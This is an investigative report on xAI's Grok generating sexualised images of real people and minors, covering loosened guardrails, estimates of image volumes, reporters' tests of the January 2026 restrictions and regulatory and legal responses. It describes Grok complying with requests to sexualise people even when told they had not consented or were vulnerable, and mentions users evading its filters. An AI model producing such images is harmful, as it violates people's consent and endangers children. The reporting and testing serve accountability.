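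Grok broke the written policy most clearly when it made sexual images of children, as Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) pointed out. The policy was less clear about adults, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is not obviously "pornographic", even if she never agreed to it. SpaceXSI's current *Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits "undressing or nudifying real persons" and any alteration that puts a real person in an intimate or sexual context.

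xAI may also have loosened its detection of CSAM. An anonymous source with knowledge of xAI questioned whether the company still used outside tools from Thorn and Hive, and thought that relying on Grok for these checks could be riskier. Thorn told Gold that it no longer worked directly with X, and Hive did not respond. Thorn's statement supports the source's doubt but does not settle it, because it covers X and not the tools xAI used for Grok.

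### The December opening

In December 2025, xAI merged its editing tools into X and let every account holder make AI pictures. Virginia's complaint dates the change to that month. It affected access more than any filter. In its 5 January 2026 letter to regulators, *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, the Consumer Federation said the August version was a standalone app that made it somewhat harder to use real photographs.

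Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph already posted on X, and Grok published the altered version in the same thread, where the poster's followers could see it. Users didn't have to find a picture, open another app or post the result themselves. David Thiel, a former chief technology officer of the Stanford Internet Observatory, told the Post that the merger let sexual images spread at unprecedented speed and scale.

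The abuse may have grown out of a harmless use. According to Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, adult performers seem to have started the trend by asking Grok for sexualised images of themselves as marketing. Other users then made the same requests about women who had not consented. A filter that checks only the prompt and the picture can't tell these cases apart. xAI could have allowed such edits only for photographs of the account holder, but it would have needed a way to verify who was pictured.

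xAI and Musk have blamed misuse. In January 2026 Musk suggested that "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts" might sometimes do something unexpected and said that the company fixed such bugs immediately. After the states sued, X's Safety account posted that the people responsible had deliberately violated the terms of service, as Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes* reported. Some users did look for ways around the limits, and Virginia alleges that they traded them openly while the companies failed to respond promptly.

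But hacking does not explain the many cases in which users simply asked. AI Forensics, a European non-profit group, examined 50,000 requests from the last week of December and found many plain words about clothing in them. If a user asks in ordinary language and gets the picture, either there was no filter or its threshold allowed the request.

Evidence of Musk's own view of the limits comes mainly from one anonymous source. The source told Gold that Musk had been unhappy about "over-censoring" for a long time and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine at a meeting with staff from several xAI teams in the weeks before the scandal. Three senior safety employees announced their departures around the time of the meeting.

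The source did not identify the restrictions that Musk disliked or say that staff later removed any. Virginia goes further in its complaint, alleging that Musk personally pressed employees to loosen the limits on Imagine as xAI trailed its rivals in 2025, according to FOX 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* (2026).

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who was herself the subject of sexualised Grok images, told the Post that Musk would show her messages in which he asked xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", a slang term she did not claim to understand. She is in a custody dispute with Musk over their son, which gives her a reason to think badly of him, and her account of the messages does not mention images. Together, these accounts make it likely that Musk wanted fewer limits on Grok, but they are weak evidence that he ordered any particular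 change to the image tools.

### Warnings from X's safety staff

Two anonymous sources told Siddiqui and colleagues that X's safety teams repeatedly warned management, in meetings and messages, that the platform's AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. A separate source told Gold that staff had also raised concerns about inappropriate content with Musk. The Post does not date the warnings, but The Information reported in November 2025 that X employees feared Grok's image tool could spread illegal or harmful images, so at least some of the concern preceded the opening in December.

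The staff who understood the risk did not control Grok's limits; xAI did. Two sources said the X teams struggled to work out which xAI team to contact. A small group of senior leaders at xAI held much of the responsibility for preventing widespread harm, so there may have been no obvious team to handle outside complaints.

X could not easily remove the images afterwards either. One source said that its moderation filters were poorly equipped for a surge of AI-generated nudity. They typically found CSAM by matching hashes of known images, which does not work on a picture Grok has just made. xAI opened the image tools to every account even though X's own safety staff had warned that the platform was not ready.

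These warnings could help show what executives knew. According to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026), Virginia treats the company's promotion of Grok's "rebellious streak" as a sign that executives knew it could produce NCII and CSAM. This inference is weak, because a slogan about a chatbot's personality is little evidence of what its image generator can do. Messages from safety staff would be much better evidence, if the states can obtain them.

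### The alleged motive

Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that Musk and his colleagues "saw a market opportunity for more profits" and removed industry-standard safeguards to bring a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. His complaint calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, makes a similar claim in the press release *Oregon AG suit against Grok to protect children* (2026). He told reporters it was "an intentional business decision", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026).

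The theory predates the lawsuits. In a January 2026 letter, 35 attorneys general had already described explicit content in Grok as "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The repetition of the theory in November does not add to the evidence.

SpaceXSI, as xAI now calls itself, rejects the accusation in general terms. In a statement to Rankin, it called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent" and said that neither it nor explicit images of real people made without consent had any place in Grok. It also said that it had acted promptly to tighten protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool. The company thus responded to the charge that it tolerated abuse, but did not address whether executives weakened the limits to attract users.

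Musk's post about VHS, the promotion of user active seconds and the instructions for the companions all support a commercial motive. But Musk had also long criticised "woke" models and what he considered censorship, and xAI had marketed Grok from the outset as willing to answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". The image tool of August 2024 was already unusually permissive, months before the push for users that the Post describes. Musk may have believed both that the limits were wrong and that removing them would be good for business, and the public evidence cannot show which mattered more.

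### What did the loosening earn?

Grok used to rank dozens of places below ChatGPT among Apple's free apps, which bothered Musk. In early January 2026 it ranked first in several regions, and Musk boasted that it was "hitting #1 on the App Store in one country after another". By the time of the Post's investigation it was in the top ten alongside ChatGPT and Gemini. The research firm Sensor Tower estimated that the app's average daily downloads worldwide were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same days of December.

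The January window coincided with the scandal, so these figures may not simply reflect demand for looser limits. People might have downloaded Grok to undress someone in a photograph, out of curiosity after reading about it, or to check what it would do to their own photographs. News coverage brought in all of these groups at once. The loosening caused this attention, so xAI did benefit from it in a sense. But a rise caused by notoriety may fade when the coverage ends, while users who value a feature are more likely to stay.

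Musk was also promoting a new Grok model and its "up-to-the-second information" during the weeks of the scandal. People get new phones at Christmas, which could raise January downloads regardless of Grok. Spicy mode had been available since August, so its existence alone cannot explain a jump five months later.

xAI's response to the scandal may also have increased downloads. In early January, X limited image editing on the platform to paying subscribers, but Virginia alleges that the standalone app and website stayed free. Some users who lost the free tool on X probably installed the app instead. If so, part of the 72% came from a new restriction in one place and the lack of one in another.

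The only revenue figure comes from Virginia's complaint, which alleges, according to FOX 5 DC, that the paywall raised X's mobile in-app revenue by 18% in a single day. The figure measures the effect of charging for a tool that X had been giving away, not the profit from loosening the tool's limits. It suggests that some people wanted the tool enough to pay for it.

A one-day figure is weak evidence of lasting income. If revenue had returned to normal the next day, the rise would have added about 0.6% to a 30-day month. The gain was larger if new subscribers kept paying, but they may have cancelled after the first month. The total also covers all purchases made through X's app, and some people may have subscribed for other reasons while the platform was in the news.

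Download and subscription figures for August 2025 would be a better test of the commercial motive. xAI launched spicy mode that month, before the flood of images on X and the worldwide coverage that followed, so any rise would be easier to attribute to the feature.

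## How much sexualised material did Grok produce, and how sound are the estimates?

Grok posted about 4.6 million images on X between 29 December 2025 and 8 January 2026. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online hate and disinformation, produced the most widely quoted estimate, that about 3 million of them were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Three other counts from the same weeks covered different dates and used different definitions, but in each, sexualised pictures made up a large part of Grok's output.

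### Four counts and their definitions

CCDH drew a random sample of 20,000 images. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini classified each one by whether it was photorealistic, whether it was sexualised and the apparent age of the people in it, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). The definition of sexualised, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, was broad. It covered sexual poses and fluids, but also anyone in "underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing", so a realistic picture of a man in swimming trunks would count.

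The New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) counted only sexualised images of women. The reporters ran 525,000 images through one model that detected women and another that classified images as sexual or not, then checked a selection by hand. The article links to OpenAI's moderation classifier, which was probably the second model. The reporters describe their estimate as conservative.

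AI Forensics, a European non-profit, published its count in *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026). It used Google's Gemini to judge whether people in 20,000 images wore "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini, and a manual check of 100 images confirmed the proportions. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, examined one day of Grok's posts, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

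| Count | Period | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Realistic images of people in sexual poses or revealing clothing, including swimwear | 65% of images |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of images |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% of images |
| Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | "Sexually suggestive or nudifying" images | About 6,700 an hour |

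These shares are closer than they appear. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire looked like women, so about 43% of all the images showed women dressed that way. That is close to the newspaper's minimum of 41%, although the two samples overlap only on 1 January. CCDH's 65% also includes men and clothed people in sexual poses.

### From 20,000 images to 3 million

CCDH found 12,995 sexualised images in its sample, of which 101 appeared to show children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces these counts and the estimates for all of X, which are 3,002,712 sexualised images, including 23,338 that appeared to show children. Dividing each estimate by that category's share of the sample gives a total of about 4,621,000 images, sexualised or not, so each sampled image represents about 231 on X.

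- Sexualised images: 12,995 ÷ 20,000 = 64.98%, and 64.98% of 4,621,000 is about 3.0 million.
- Sexualised images of children: 101 ÷ 20,000 = 0.505%, and 0.505% of 4,621,000 is about 23,300.

Because the sample was random, the uncertainty from examining 20,000 images instead of all of them can be measured by the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share found and n is the sample size. Here it is 0.34 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, or 64.3% to 65.6%, which is 2.97 million to 3.03 million images.

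The estimate for children is much less precise because it rests on 101 images. The 95% interval for that count is about 82 to 123, which corresponds to 19,000 to 28,000 images on X. The often-repeated "one every 41 seconds" is the same estimate expressed as a rate, with an interval of one every 34 to 50 seconds.

Conger and colleagues' count is consistent with CCDH's total. Using data from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, they counted more than 4.4 million Grok images from 31 December to 8 January, and 311,762 in the nine days before that. CCDH's period is the same plus 29 and 30 December, so its total should be between about 4.4 million and 4.8 million, and it is. The agreement matters because Musk sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on hate speech, and readers might suspect the group of exaggerating. A court dismissed that suit, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.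 Both totals could still be wrong in the same way if they came from similar analytics services.

The classifier adds more uncertainty than the sampling does. Red Hot Cyber puts the classifier's F1 score, a combined measure of missed images and mistaken labels, at 95%. A classifier could get that score by finding every sexualised image but also labelling some other images as sexualised, or by making no such false labels but missing some sexualised images. If the score applies to the "sexualised" label, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.7 million to 3.3 million, a range ten times as wide as the sampling error.

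A CCDH spokesperson described the sample as "manually reviewed" in South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*. According to Red Hot Cyber, however, people checked only the images of children by hand, so the much larger count of sexualised adults would depend on the model.

Neither calculation accounts for the choice of definition, which probably matters most. Excluding ordinary swimwear would lower the number. The 3 million total combines images of women in one-piece swimsuits with images of women covered in sexual fluid, which most people would consider far worse.

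### How many of the images lacked consent?

CCDH did not examine the requests or the original photographs. According to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH acknowledged that it could not tell edited photographs from images of people Grok had invented. It also could not tell whether an original was already sexualised or whether the person shown had agreed.

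Others dropped this qualification when they repeated the estimate. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), calls all 3 million images non-consensual, which CCDH's data cannot support. Virginia's complaint does not use that label, but it also cites the 3 million estimate, so it is not a separate count.

Some of the images were certainly consensual. Copyleaks traced the start of the trend to adult performers who used Grok on their own photographs, but Gold reports no count from the company. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* observed that adult creators seemed to be driving a sizable part of the visible feed. But a sexualised original does not establish consent to altered versions. Mikomi, a costume performer who posts erotica, told Bloomberg that users treated her own pictures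 as permission to make others without her consent, including some in fetish outfits.

Bouchaud has the best evidence on who was asking Grok for images. Of 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, 95.3% were replies, and 97.5% of those replies came from someone other than the original poster. If requests for images followed the same pattern, strangers or acquaintances made nearly all of them. But only some of the posts, about a quarter or more, asked for an image. The rest included ordinary questions to the chatbot. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a later policy brief by AI Forensics, describes all 50,000 as requests for images, which the original analysis does not support.

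Public figures appeared in only 6% of the images in Bouchaud's sample, so most of the people shown were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. A large share of the 3 million images were therefore probably made without consent, but nobody has measured that share. Even if it were one in ten, Grok would have posted about 300,000 such images in 11 days.

That figure is also hard to compare with older sites. Conger and colleagues note that Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Those videos were sexual, while many of Grok's images were still pictures of people in swimwear. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) used a stricter definition on the message board 4chan. It excluded every picture that a classifier did not label sexually explicit, but counted all the videos because over 98% of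 a manually checked sample of 200 were AI-made sexual content. It counted 24,105 images and videos in 41 days. Filtering Grok's pictures the same way would make the comparison fairer and lower Grok's total by an unknown amount.

### Why Oh's hourly figure is lower

CCDH's estimate works out at about 11,400 sexualised images an hour over the 264 hours it covers, compared with Oh's 6,700. The gap comes from the number of images of all kinds, not from a stricter definition on Oh's part, because Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, a higher share than CCDH's 65%. If the 85% applies to the day of Oh's count, Grok posted about 7,900 images an hour that day. CCDH's total for all images averages 17,500 an hour, and the newspaper's averages 20,400.

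Even if Grok was less busy on 5 and 6 January, that probably does not explain the whole difference. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced on 6 January that a four-day surge in traffic had produced the highest engagement in X's history, though he did not mention the images. Oh may also have collected only some of Grok's posts, or counted posts, which can contain several pictures, while the others counted pictures. The 6,700 is therefore more useful as a rough minimum for one day than as a correction to CCDH's average.

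Oh compared Grok with the five other leading sites for this kind of image, which "averaged 79" new undressing images an hour. heise online's *At times, thousands of sexualized deepfakes per hour from Grok* treats 79 as the combined output of all five, which would make Grok's output about 85 times theirs. If each site averaged 79, Grok's output would be about 17 times their combined total.

### Did the amount change over time?

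Nobody seems to have measured the share of sexualised images before late December. Bouchaud's sample began on 25 December and ended just as the surge started, and the other counts came later. The difference between Bouchaud's 53% and CCDH's 65% doesn't show that the share rose, because the two used different definitions.

The total number of images supports a firmer conclusion. Grok posted about 14 times as many images in the nine days from 31 December as in the nine days before. Even if all 311,762 earlier images had been sexualised, which is far too high an estimate, the newspaper's minimum of 1.8 million sexualised images of women would be nearly six times as many. The number of sexualised images therefore rose at least that much, provided Tweet Binder's totals are roughly right.

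The surge in images could have happened without xAI relaxing a filter in December, because the number of images depends on how many people ask as well as on how often Grok complies. On 29 December, X users gained a one-click way to edit any image on the platform, and two days later Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Grok may already have been permissive before millions of people learned about the tool. The anonymous estimate that it complied with about 90% of undressing requests in spring 2025 is weak evidence for this.

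None of the four counts includes the share of requests that Grok refused, which is needed to measure the guardrail itself. A separate analysis, CIR's *Grok’d*, examined 1,625 requests from 7 January and found that 72% concerned women and that 98% of those were sexualised. It cannot give a refusal rate either, because it included only requests that were already abusive. Only AI Forensics repeated its own measurement. Its follow-up report, *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), found that the share of images with people in minimal attire fell below 10% after X added restrictions.

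### Images of children

In Bouchaud's report, 2% of images showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, while CCDH's count of children comes to 0.5%. The 2% includes people in any kind of clothing, as well as 18-year-olds, who are adults. CCDH counted only sexualised images of people who were "clearly under the age of 18". Applying the 2% to all 4.6 million images would give about 92,000, but most of those would not be sexualised.

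The closer comparison is with the 30 images (0.15% of the sample) that Bouchaud's manual check identified as showing girls or young women in minimal attire. CCDH's count was more than three times as high in a sample of the same size. The difference is too large to be due to chance, but CCDH used a wider definition and its sample covered the surge. Even the lower rate would mean about 7,000 such images among 4.6 million.

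Both groups had to judge age from appearance. Women in Bouchaud's images had a median apparent age of 22.5, so many looked only a few years over 18, and a small error could put a person on the wrong side of that age. CCDH checked by hand the images its model had labelled as showing children and kept only the clear cases. This removed adults mislabelled as children but could not recover children mislabelled as adults. If the model missed one child in five, the estimate would rise from about 23,000 to 29,000.

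CCDH's estimate of 23,000 also leaves out cartoons. Red Hot Cyber gives a separate estimate of about 9,900 cartoon images of children, mostly in anime style, which corresponds to only about 43 images in the sample. CCDH found that some of the realistic images involved real children, including a schoolgirl whose selfie Grok had edited to put her in a bikini, and four child actors. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month* reports that 29 of the 101 images were still public on X on 15 January. Images could remain accessible through a direct link even after their posts were gone.

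### Musk's denial and private use

In January 2026 Musk wrote that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok. Literally zero." His statement covers only naked images, so it leaves out the girls in bikinis that CCDH found and those in transparent clothes that Bouchaud found. Bouchaud also documented a case in which Grok put a teenage girl in an explicit sexual pose on request. Musk could therefore have been telling the truth about what he knew while Grok was producing thousands of sexualised pictures of children. CCDH cannot directly refute his claim about nudity because its researchers took steps to avoid viewing CSAM.

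Evidence about naked images comes from elsewhere. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) reported that users of a dark web forum had shared topless pictures of underage girls and said that Grok made them. The foundation, a British organisation that works to stop child sexual abuse online, saw the images. The claim that Grok made them came from the users, who could have used another tool or lied. But a company would have to investigate such reports before asserting "literally zero".

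Musk also referred only to images, but heise online describes short videos on Grok's website that apparently showed minors. AI Forensics found them among files that users seem to have thought were private. The website's share button made some of these files visible to Google.

All four counts cover only what Grok posted publicly on X. People who used the standalone app or the website could make pictures without publishing them, and Wired found more extreme material there than on X. The total must therefore be higher than the estimate of 3 million, but it is unclear how much higher, because Google indexed only files that users had shared.

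### The reports to the clearinghouse

Virginia alleges in its complaint that xAI sent more than 135,000 reports of suspected online child exploitation to NCMEC between September and December 2025, according to FOX 5 DC. It also alleges that more than 90% of the reports were initially unusable to police because xAI withheld basic information about users and their locations until NCMEC intervened.

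The 135,000 reports do not measure how many abusive images Grok made. A report of suspected exploitation could be about a photograph that a user uploaded or a request that Grok refused, and several reports could be about one person. The reporting period overlaps with CCDH's by only three days, so the reports cannot confirm the estimate of 23,000. A high number might even mean that xAI was detecting abuse well.

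The allegation about missing data is more damaging, because police have little to investigate when a report gives no user or location. FOX 5 DC's account does not make clear how many reports became usable after NCMEC stepped in, or whether xAI left the information out deliberately or because its reporting system was poor. If the total is accurate, xAI was still running some form of detection in autumn 2025, whether or not it had stopped using Thorn and Hive.

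## What made xAI tighten the limits again, and did the changes hold?

xAI first restricted Grok's image tools on 9 January 2026, the day after CCDH's 11-day count ended. By 14 January it had also barred certain edits of real people on X and promised further blocks in places where such images are illegal. Sexualised pictures soon became much rarer among Grok's public posts. However, at the end of January Grok still made them for people who used the chatbot directly, and reporters were still finding them online in June.

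### Three restrictions in six days

The French government was among the first to object, accusing Grok on 2 January of generating "clearly illegal" sexual content without people's consent. It said this might breach the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, according to Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026). Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain how it was protecting users in Britain. That week the European Commission ordered X to preserve all its internal documents and data on Grok until the end of the year, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

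X answered Ofcom by the deadline, and the same day xAI limited image generation and editing on X to paying subscribers. Bloomberg reported in *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) that people could still make pictures in the standalone Grok app without paying. The paywall reduced the number of people who could make sexualised images on X, but subscribers could still make them with Grok. The paywall may also have deterred some abusers, since a payment makes a user easier to identify.

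Grok's behaviour on X then changed for subscribers too. Gold reported on 14 January, in *Elon Musk's Grok appears to modify image generation after outcry*, that Copyleaks had found Grok answering fewer image requests and sometimes describing a scene in words or drawing a toned-down picture of someone else. AI Forensics found that under 10% of Grok's images on 13 and 14 January showed people in minimal attire. The paywall probably does not explain that drop by itself. It would reduce the number of images, but the share showing people in minimal attire would fall so far only if subscribers asked for very different pictures from everyone else. A new filter or instruction is a likelier explanation.

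xAI announced the second restriction on 14 January. It said that it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. The bar applied to everyone on X, including subscribers, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Huo (2026), in *Elon Musk's X to block AI chatbot Grok from making explicit images*, described it as a bar on tagging Grok to make explicit public images. Neither description covers a picture that a user makes privately.

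California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on the same day. Researchers had begun to measure the change on 13 January, so his announcement cannot have caused it, although his office might have contacted xAI earlier. Ofcom's formal investigation, which opened on 12 January, is a more likely cause. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site. By 14 January, Indonesia and Malaysia had banned Grok.

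The third restriction depended on location. X promised further blocks in places "where such content is illegal" but did not name the places, according to the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Musk had said that Grok's "operating principle" was to obey the laws of any country or state. This protects people unevenly. If xAI applies the law of the user's location, someone in a country with no relevant law can alter a photograph of a woman who lives in a country that has one. xAI also has to decide which pictures each law forbids, and a law against fake nudes may not cover fake bikini pictures.

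Ofcom called the measures "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. The European Commission said it would assess them carefully and opened its own investigation of X on 26 January. It is difficult to trace any particular restriction to that investigation or the January letter from 35 American attorneys general.

### Tests of the new limits

After X announced the restrictions, nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, tested the Grok chatbot for *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (3 February 2026). They uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, told Grok that the pictures showed friends, colleagues or strangers who had not agreed to any editing, and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions.

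Between 14 and 16 January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the pictures to degrade the person. In a second round, on 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 requests (67%). xAI might have tightened something, but a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if nothing had changed. X and xAI did not answer when Reuters asked what they had altered between the rounds.

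Grok failed to comply with 24 requests across both rounds, but it called the request inappropriate in only seven of those cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or drew a different person who seemed to be AI-generated. Some of these failures may have been faults in the service, so Grok's safeguards may have blocked fewer than 24 requests.

The reporters gave identical or nearly identical prompts to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused every one. The test included no innocent requests, so it did not measure whether these rivals refuse too much. But the requests were easy to judge, because the user had said that the person in the photograph had not consented.

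The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sexual acts, and Grok did not produce any. The test therefore shows that Grok ignored a lack of consent, but not how explicit its pictures of real people could become. It also does not prove the January announcement false, because that announcement concerned the Grok account on X, and Reuters found that the public account was no longer producing as many sexualised images.

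The results are harder to reconcile with the promise to block illegal images. A reporter in London asked Grok to put a male colleague in a bikini, describing him as shy and saying he would not like it, and Grok made the picture. The reporter then said the colleague had been abused as a child, and Grok made more humiliating versions. A lawyer told Reuters that people who create non-consensual sexualised images in Britain can face prosecution. Either xAI's block did not cover private chats in Britain, or the company did not consider these images illegal there.

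A reporter for The Verge had similar results with photographs of himself. Grok undressed him for free in the app, on the website and in X's chat interface, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. The headline suggests that Grok may by then have protected women better than men. Any such protection was incomplete, because Grok had also put a woman in a purple bikini for Reuters after the user said she had not given permission.

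### What reporters found in spring and summer

In April, NBC News reported that dozens of sexual videos made with Grok were publicly visible on X. VnExpress's *AI Grok tiếp tục bị phát hiện tạo ảnh khiêu dâm* (2026), a Vietnamese account of the findings, adds that users could no longer get sexualised images of minors or fully nude images. If that is right, xAI had blocked the worst content by April but still allowed some sexual images. xAI replied that it prohibited non-consensual explicit deepfakes and the undressing of real people. It said it monitored use continuously, analysed attempts to evade its controls in real time, updated its models frequently and used additional filters.

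In June, WIRED found dozens more sexualised deepfakes of celebrities and of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a member of the US Congress, still accessible through Grok's website. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some were photorealistic and others stylised. According to IBTimes UK, xAI removed the links WIRED had found. Images can stay online long after a company fixes the filter that let them through, so the discovery is better evidence of slow removal than of what Grok would make in June.

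There were also signs that users could still get past the filters. InternetUA reports that people described what they wanted indirectly, and Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) notes that guides to evading the restrictions were publicly available. Users evading the filters is different from xAI loosening them, but five months had passed since xAI's January promise, and the company could read the guides too.

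Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that xAI's new restrictions were effective, though that doesn't mean they were failing. In preliminary findings published just before SpaceX's stock market listing, the commissioner also concluded that xAI might have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate protections from the start, InternetUA reports.

The Canadian Centre for Child Protection identified 65 cases from December and January in which Grok made sexualised or exploitative images involving children, according to Digital Trends' *Child abuse material continues to surface on X despite Elon Musk's promises* (2026). Some of the children were already known to the authorities as victims of abuse. Because the cases predate the restrictions, they add to the evidence of harm but cannot show whether the later limits held.

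The same article reports that The New York Times found more than 75 previously flagged abuse images posted on X between January and June. X should be able to detect such images by matching hashes, and the article does not say that Grok made them. X said it had acted against 780,000 accounts in a single month and had sent 1.3 million images to NCMEC in 2026, leading to 543 arrests. These figures cover the whole platform, so they are weak evidence about Grok.

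SpaceXSI responded to the November lawsuits by blaming users who broke its terms and worked around its safeguards. According to its statement, reported by Gantert in The Epoch Times, automated systems screen every prompt before Grok makes an image and every image it makes, and the company tests and adjusts these systems as users change their tactics.

The company could screen everything and still block little of it. The Reuters reporters had not disguised their requests, so the company's explanation does not fit their results in January. Its description of the safeguards may be accurate for November, but the tests and investigations above were all earlier and cannot show how well the current screening works.

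### British and European law in December 2026

Neither Britain nor the EU has reached a decision on X's responsibility for Grok's images. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) was still open when Ofcom updated it on 14 October. Ofcom had not issued a provisional notice of contravention, which must come before a final decision, but promised another update later in the year.

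In October Ofcom narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content and set aside, for now, X's duties to protect children from pornography. It had found that accounts without verified ages could sometimes reach age-restricted pornography on X, and X corrected this when Ofcom raised it. This is the only concrete change that Ofcom's October update credits to the case, and Ofcom said the problem was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the investigation.

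The Online Safety Act also gives Ofcom less power over the standalone Grok than over X. Whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on whether it lets users interact with one another, provides search or produces pornography, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. Many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. Ofcom set out these limits on 3 February, the day Reuters published its test. In January it had asked xAI for urgent clarification and was considering whether the company might have broken the Act too. In September Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks to put measures in place against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes. That deadline concerned the spread of images on platforms, not their creation by generators.

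The European Commission's case was also undecided on 3 December, when Vergnolle (2026) argued in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that it would test whether the EU can enforce its own rules. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three published annual risk reports mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. One report described CSAM as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread on X as a "low risk item".

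Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If she is right, X failed in its duty before anyone used Grok to undress a stranger, and the Commission would not have to settle how many of the resulting images were illegal. X might reply that Grok is a separate service, especially when people use its app or website. Vergnolle acknowledges that Grok comes in three variants but concludes that none of them justifies leaving it out of X's reports.

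An EU ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or CSAM took effect on 2 December 2026 under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that companies may not sell, deploy or use such systems in the EU, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Individuals can complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

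The ban also affects general-purpose image generators. Providers may not put an AI system on the EU market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against such material, like safe prompt design or abuse detection, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). xAI could therefore break the law if Grok lacks adequate safeguards, even if it never advertises Grok for undressing people.

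The ban's definition of an intimate image may leave a large gap. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) says the definition covers an identifiable person's intimate body parts and sexually explicit acts. A picture of a woman in a bikini may show neither, although bikini edits were at the centre of the January scandal. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, says they included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, and the final text may clarify what counts.

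Enforcement is uneven. On the day the ban began, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular undressing websites, according to a German think tank that UA.News cites. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed regulators, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments. The EU's AI Office shares responsibility with national authorities, so these national gaps would matter less for Grok if the office handles its case. The Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps off their services.

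### American law and the lawsuits

The main federal law on these images is the Take It Down Act of 2025. According to *Grok’s ‘Spicy’ AI Video Setting Will Lead to Sexual Abuse*, by RAINN, an American group that campaigns against sexual violence, the Act makes it a crime to share intimate images without consent, including AI deepfakes, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours. It does not directly require image generators to refuse requests. Many of Grok's images may also fall outside the Act because they showed swimwear instead of nudity. Gold noted that people who made sexualised images of minors could still face prosecution.

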